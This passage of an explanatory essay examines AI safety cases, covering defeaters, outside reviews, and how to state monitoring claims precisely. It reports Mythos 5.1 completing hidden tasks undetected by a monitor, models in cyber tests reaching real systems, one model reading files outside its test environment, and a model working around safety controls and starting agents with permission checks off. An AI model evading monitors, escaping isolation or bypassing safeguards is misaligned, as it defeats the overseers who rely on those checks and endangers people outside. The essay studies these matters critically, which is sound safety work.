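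Anthropic reports that in a test called LinuxArena, Mythos 5.1 completed hidden tasks without detection in 22% of attempts without extended reasoning and 13.9% with it. An earlier model, Mythos Preview, did so in 15% of attempts in both settings, against a weaker monitor. Anthropic concluded that the first claim was not significantly weaker than before, partly because its monitor had improved. This conclusion is a judgment, based on those measurements, about how much stealth is too much.

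### Confirmation bias and written doubts

The people who write a safety case usually work for the company that wants to release the system. Bloomfield and Rushby consider complacency and confirmation bias the main hazards here. Someone who expects the system to be safe will tend to look for evidence that supports that view and stop once they have enough.

People writing a safety case can record doubts in it as "defeaters", each of which targets a claim, a step of reasoning or a piece of evidence. They must either refute each defeater with a separate argument or openly accept it as a remaining risk. The defeater stays in the case so that a later reviewer with the same doubt can see the answer. The writers can also try to refute the claim that the system is *unsafe*, or ask another team to write a counter-case.

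Defeaters can also show that evidence would be almost as likely if the claim were false. Suppose an assessor thinks a model's safeguards are equally likely to be strong or weak, and testers then fail to break them. If strong safeguards would survive the test 95% of the time and weak ones 60% of the time, the assessor's confidence that the safeguards are strong should rise only to about 61%. If weak ones would survive just 5% of the time, it should rise to 95%. To answer a defeater such as "the testers were not skilled enough", the developer has to find out how likely weak safeguards were to survive the test.

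Writing down doubts is less useful if the authors choose only those they can answer. Anthropic's August report lists four limitations, including that models may have stronger covert abilities, and may recognise tests more often, than the company believes. These doubts are serious and remain open. Anthropic also asked Mythos 5 to review the report with access to internal documents. According to iXBT's article, Mythos 5 wrote that the report was mostly candid, but that one section was more reassuring than the full record allowed and the most informative incident was missing. Anthropic published the review and called the criticism fair. That is to the company's credit, but Mythos 5 is not an independent reviewer, because its own safety is in question.

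Outside reviewers can be more independent, though their access varies. thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, could have requested an external review of the August report but had not. METR did review the misalignment section. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight and based only on the company's internal version of the report. Such a review can find gaps in the argument but can't check whether the evidence is accurate. Anthropic could veto publication or redact the text, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

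METR also assessed the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The assessment covered four weeks ending in mid-March, before the incidents that led Anthropic to change its rating.

In September 2026, OpenAI published a paper on safety cases for training. Training needs its own safety case because the model changes while developers are still gathering evidence about it. Results from a test on Monday may no longer hold on Friday, so the safety case has to cover how much the model can change before it needs new tests, and which results should stop the run. It also has to cover the training environment.

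### When isolation failed

Developers test models for dangerous skills in environments they believe are cut off from outside systems. In July and August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models in cybersecurity tests had reached real ones. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI then tightened isolation, network access and permissions across its research systems, and paused its largest planned training run of one type while it strengthened safeguards.

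The claim that these tests were safe to run depended on their isolation. The argument that "the model may attack anything in the test, because nothing in the test is real" is valid, but it gives no protection if the network connection is open. More test runs do not help, because every run with the same faulty setting has the same open connection.

An operator can check the condition fairly easily instead of assuming it holds. Before each run, a simple program can try to reach an outside address, and the operator can stop the test if the program succeeds. This check would not find every route out. In later outside testing, Mythos 5.1 used a flaw in its test environment to read files outside that environment, an incident that Anthropic rated as low severity.

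The August Risk Report disclosed another false condition. According to iXBT's article, the filters that block help with biological weapons were off for eleven months on platforms where contractors gave feedback on Anthropic's models. About 50,000 vetted contractors had 133 million conversations there. One internal setting had switched off both the filters and the logging, so the monitoring systems received no sign of the problem. The previous Risk Report, published while the filters were off, did not address these platforms as a source of risk.

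After finding the problem, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search all the conversations. The model flagged 1,197, and staff read 62 of those closely and found no clearly malicious use. This is reassuring, but how much so depends on how many harmful conversations the search would have missed. Anthropic also concluded that other undiscovered problems had become more likely, as an assessor should when a condition turns out to be false.

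### Rewriting a published claim

In the summary of the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic reports that its monitoring of internal use found the model working around safety controls "in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions" (a completion is one output from the model). Anthropic says it found no overtly malicious actions.

The event and the unit are fairly clear, but the summary does not give the number of completions or the share of malicious actions that the monitoring would catch. Suppose the monitoring covered *n* completions, found no malicious actions, and would catch a share *c* of them. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the rate of malicious actions is about 3/(*nc*). For 10 million completions and a share of 80%, that is roughly 4 in 10 million. If the model could hide every malicious action, *c* would be zero and there would be no bound.

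Using only what Anthropic published in the card, one could rewrite the claim like this:

While Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, monitoring found that the model worked around a safety control, or started other agents with permission checks switched off, in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the completions covered. It apparently did so to finish the user's task, and the monitoring found no openly malicious action. These results apply only to this model, the work Anthropic's staff gave it and actions the monitoring can recognise. In a separate test, the model completed hidden tasks undetected in 14% to 22% of attempts, so the true rate of such behaviour may be higher than the monitoring found. Anthropic gives no confidence level for how well the results predict behaviour elsewhere. Its view that the risk of catastrophe is low is a judgment that also depends on other arguments.
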